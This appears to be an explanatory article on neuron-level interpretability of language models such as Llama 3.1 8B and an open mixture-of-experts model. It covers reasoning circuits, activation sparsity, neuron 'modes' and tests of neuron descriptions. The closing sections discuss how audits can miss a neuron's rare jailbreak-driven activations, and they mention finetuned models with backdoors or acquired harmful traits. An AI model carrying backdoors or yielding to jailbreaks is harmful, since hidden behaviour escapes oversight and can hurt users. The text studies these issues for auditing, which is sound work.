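The second test used 50 questions that require two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A model can answer by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Anthropic had already found these steps in one of its own models using a kind of transcoder. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

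On the Dallas question, attribution picked out 257 neurons. The researchers used the automatic descriptions by Choi and colleagues to choose 23 with especially clear meanings, then sorted them into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". In the Dallas group, one neuron's description mentions mainly Houston, and another neuron responds to many places in Texas. Their descriptions alone would not have shown that these neurons help with a question about Dallas.

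The researchers then multiplied the activations in each group by a chosen factor to see how the model's answer changed. Changing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state, and changing the "say a capital" group stopped it from naming a capital. Changing five of the six groups altered the model's top answer in a way that fit their descriptions. The exception was the group for states in general. Perhaps other neurons compensate for the change, or perhaps the model represents this information but doesn't need it to answer.

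Scaling the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 by some factor between 0 and 2 changed the answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. So redundancy doesn't always protect a model from changes to a single neuron, even in a chain of reasoning.

These interventions are much stronger evidence than the descriptions. But the diagram covers only 23 of the 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues picked those 23 because they were easy to describe. The other 234 also had high attributions, so the six groups are better evidence that the model uses these steps than that the steps explain the whole answer. They also removed 12 neurons from all their circuits by hand, and they accept that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

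### Looking for groups without choosing a task

In both of these experiments, the researchers decided in advance what the model was supposed to be doing. Shilov and colleagues grouped neurons without making that decision first. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 10 million prompts, recorded the five neurons with the highest attributions in each layer, and linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict. They then found thousands of candidate groups by running an algorithm that detects tightly connected neurons in this network.

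A group of neurons had to pass three tests on a new prompt. First, removing the group had to change the prediction substantially. Second, removing almost all the MLP neurons in the same layers also had to change it substantially. Third, keeping the group while removing the rest had to leave the prediction almost unchanged. The second test matters because any group would pass the third if the MLP neurons in those layers had no effect on the prediction.

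Groups of up to 128 neurons passed on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for randomly assembled groups. To pass, a group had to account for the contribution of at least one layer, not the whole prediction. Only 3.3% of prompts had a group that accounted for 12 or more layers.

The most common kind of group completes set phrases. One such group promotes "each" only where "each other" is the likely continuation, so its function is narrower than its effect on one token would suggest. Other groups handle addition, closing brackets, or the choice between "is" and "are" after "there". Grammatical groups made up 2.9% of the total but accounted for 15.3% of the prompts that any classified group explained.

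The method considers only the last token of each prompt, so it misses neurons that prepare information at earlier tokens. It also puts every neuron in just one group at each setting, although a neuron may take part in several. The 90% of prompts without a group may involve computations spread over many more neurons, or groups that the search failed to find.

### Removing 92% of the activations

In the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges and colleagues tested whether neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model, are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. They judged neurons mainly by their role in the computation, and secondarily by whether the texts that activate a neuron share a subject.

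For each token, the router in each layer chooses experts with a total of 4,096 neurons. In their first experiment, the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, its average prediction error, rose by 2.9%.

The 92.2% figure excludes each layer's shared expert, which is active on every token and which the test left untouched. inneratom-ai calculate that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons once the shared expert is included. When they ranked all the neurons together, they had to keep 12% to stay within the same rise in loss. Most activations are therefore still unnecessary for most predictions, but the fraction that matters is larger than the 92.2% figure implies.

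The same group also points out that an expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends them, so they can look selective because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead of the router. The group hasn't run this check on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the result may differ there.

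### What the weak activations might carry

The weak activations may still carry information even though removing them raises average loss only slightly. The experiment sets 3,776 of them to zero in each layer. Suppose each would have changed the same token's logit by 0.001. If the signs were random, the changes would mostly cancel and leave about 0.06, but if they all had the same sign, they would add up to nearly 3.8, which could easily decide the prediction.

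Because average loss rose by only 2.9%, agreement of that kind can't be common on ordinary text, but it could still happen where it matters. With a starting loss of 2.00, the average would rise by the same amount if the loss on one token in 100 rose by 5.8 and the rest were unaffected. The probability of the correct token there would fall to about 1/330 of what it was. If those tokens were the steps in a calculation, the model could lose the ability to calculate with little change in its average loss.

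A gated neuron can produce a positive activation when its gate and in values are both negative. These "double-negative" activations are usually weak, so a rule that keeps only the strongest activations tends to discard them. Tigges and colleagues report restoring reasoning with double-negative activations, which suggests that removing weaker activations had damaged it. In the "again" neuron that Gerstner and Schütze studied, the double-negative combination had the clearest meaning.

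Weak activations could also contain the lower tier of features that Elhage and colleagues proposed for SoLU models, which matter mainly when no strong feature is present. A useful follow-up would be to check what the tokens with the largest loss increases have in common. The weak activations are probably close to noise if the increases are scattered at random, but if they fall on particular words, languages or kinds of reasoning, the activations have a function that doesn't show in the average loss.

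### Sorting a neuron's uses into modes

For each of a neuron's strong activations, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier components caused it and which later ones used the neuron's output. They call the result a subcircuit. They then clustered each neuron's subcircuits, so that activations involving similar components fell into the same group, or mode.

Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for the overwhelming majority of their causal effect. Neurons with several modes usually had only a few. For instance, one neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

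If we count modes instead of topics, a neuron has one function when the model uses it in only one way, even if it responds to several topics. For example, a neuron that responds to both recipes and chemistry has two topics but one mode if it helps predict a quantity through the same later neurons in both cases. A neuron that responds only to Texas could have two modes if the model uses it in one way to name the state and in another to find its capital.

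The method may be biased towards finding few modes. A neuron always writes the same vector, so the later neurons with the largest direct weights receive a similar push whatever the context. The number of modes also depends on how different two subcircuits must be before the algorithm separates them. The study's random-direction baselines help check for both problems. A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of a layer's neurons that also writes one fixed vector, and researchers can apply the same clustering to it. If random directions had as few modes as neurons do, the low count would come from the method. Only a clear difference between the two would show that neurons are special.

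The measure of causal effect has a similar limitation. If 99% of a neuron's influence is in one mode and 1% is in another, the neuron counts as having essentially one mode, even if the 1% determines whether the model gives a dangerous answer.

### Neurons that stay polysemantic

Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. A model can still use such a neuron reliably if later components also receive other signals that indicate which meaning applies.

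Suppose neuron P has an activation of 5 both in text about Colorado and in text about tornadoes. A later ReLU neuron for Denver adds P's activation to that of Q, which responds to geography, and subtracts 6. In the text about Colorado, Q has an activation of 4, so the Denver neuron's activation is 5 + 4 − 6 = 3. In the text about tornadoes, Q's activation is 0, so the sum is −1 and the Denver neuron's activation is 0. Removing P switches off the Denver neuron in the first text but has no effect on it in the second.

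Here P and Q together have a single function, though P alone does not. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* proposes that neurons generally work this way. Earlier research had shown that a polysemantic neuron's strong activations fall into coherent clusters, and the paper hypothesizes that a small set of neurons active at the same time identifies each cluster. If so, a description of a polysemantic neuron should list its clusters and the other neurons that distinguish them. If there are hundreds of these other neurons, the description would be too long to be useful.

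### Testing the descriptions

Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. They report three kinds of test.

In the first test, a judge model given only the description had to tell text that activates the neuron from random text, and it was right 95% of the time. This is easy because, as with the "days of the week" label, random text rarely includes passages that fit an overly broad description but don't activate the neuron.

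In the second, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation on each token, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. The researchers replaced the real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much of the increase in loss from removing the neuron this reversed. The simulations reversed 73% of what a perfect simulation would have reversed under the same conditions. For example, if removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.10 and a perfect simulation would lower it by 0.08, a simulation that lowers it by 0.058 scores about 73%, although it reverses only 58% of the increase.

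This test improves on the correlation that OpenAI used in 2023, because an error counts only as much as it affects the model's predictions. A simulation could score well despite many errors on activations that hardly affect the predictions, but it would score badly if it missed the few that matter. If other components act as backups and compensate for most of a neuron's absence, removing it does little damage. Any description then has little to repair, so the score is weak evidence of whether the description is right.

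For the third test, agents wrote new text intended to activate the neuron. Some of it produced stronger activations than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is strong evidence that the descriptions identify what activates a neuron, because the agents could not have succeeded by copying examples. But the descriptions may still be incomplete. An agent that knew only about the Colorado mode could write a strongly activating passage about Colorado without discovering that the neuron also responds to tornadoes.

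According to Tigges and colleagues, neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range, which is also where the descriptions are most accurate. This is encouraging, because the model depends most on the activations that people understand best. It also means that the descriptions have been tested least rigorously where the activations are weak.

### Text that nobody tested

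All of these results depend on the text the researchers used. Arora and colleagues used templates and a set of similar questions. Shilov and colleagues used mostly educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, and found that their groups were sensitive to that choice. Testingthewaters's objection that the field set out to explain behaviour in unfamiliar situations therefore applies to all of these results.

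The post lists the kinds of input that would be more convincing:

- patterns invented for the prompt, which the model has to learn as it reads
- random words and phrases
- "glitch tokens", rare vocabulary entries that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and the documents that companies use to shape a model's character
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training

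It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone does. Someone who sees a question about Dallas can already guess that the model will represent Texas, so a label would be much more useful if it helped them predict a surprising answer.

An audit can miss a neuron's rare function. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on one token in 10,000, and on one token in 10 million it is strongly active because of a jailbreak. Jailbreaks then account for 0.1% of its strong activations. An auditor who reads 200 of these activations at random has an 18% chance of seeing at least one caused by a jailbreak, while a service that processes a trillion tokens would produce about 100,000 of them.

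Shone and Dunlap's comparisons of finetuned models with the originals are the closest evidence on whether a neuron's label still holds when the model does something unexpected. Some of the finetuned models had backdoors, some had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow task, and some had picked up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. In these models, finetuning tended to reuse functions that the neurons already had. If that is true in general, a label from ordinary text should often remain valid in such cases, because the new behaviour is a new combination of old functions.

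An auditor can't make the same comparison for a jailbreak, because a jailbreak changes only the prompt and there is no second set of weights. Running the simulation test on jailbreaks, with descriptions written only from ordinary text, would show directly whether the 73% figure still holds.
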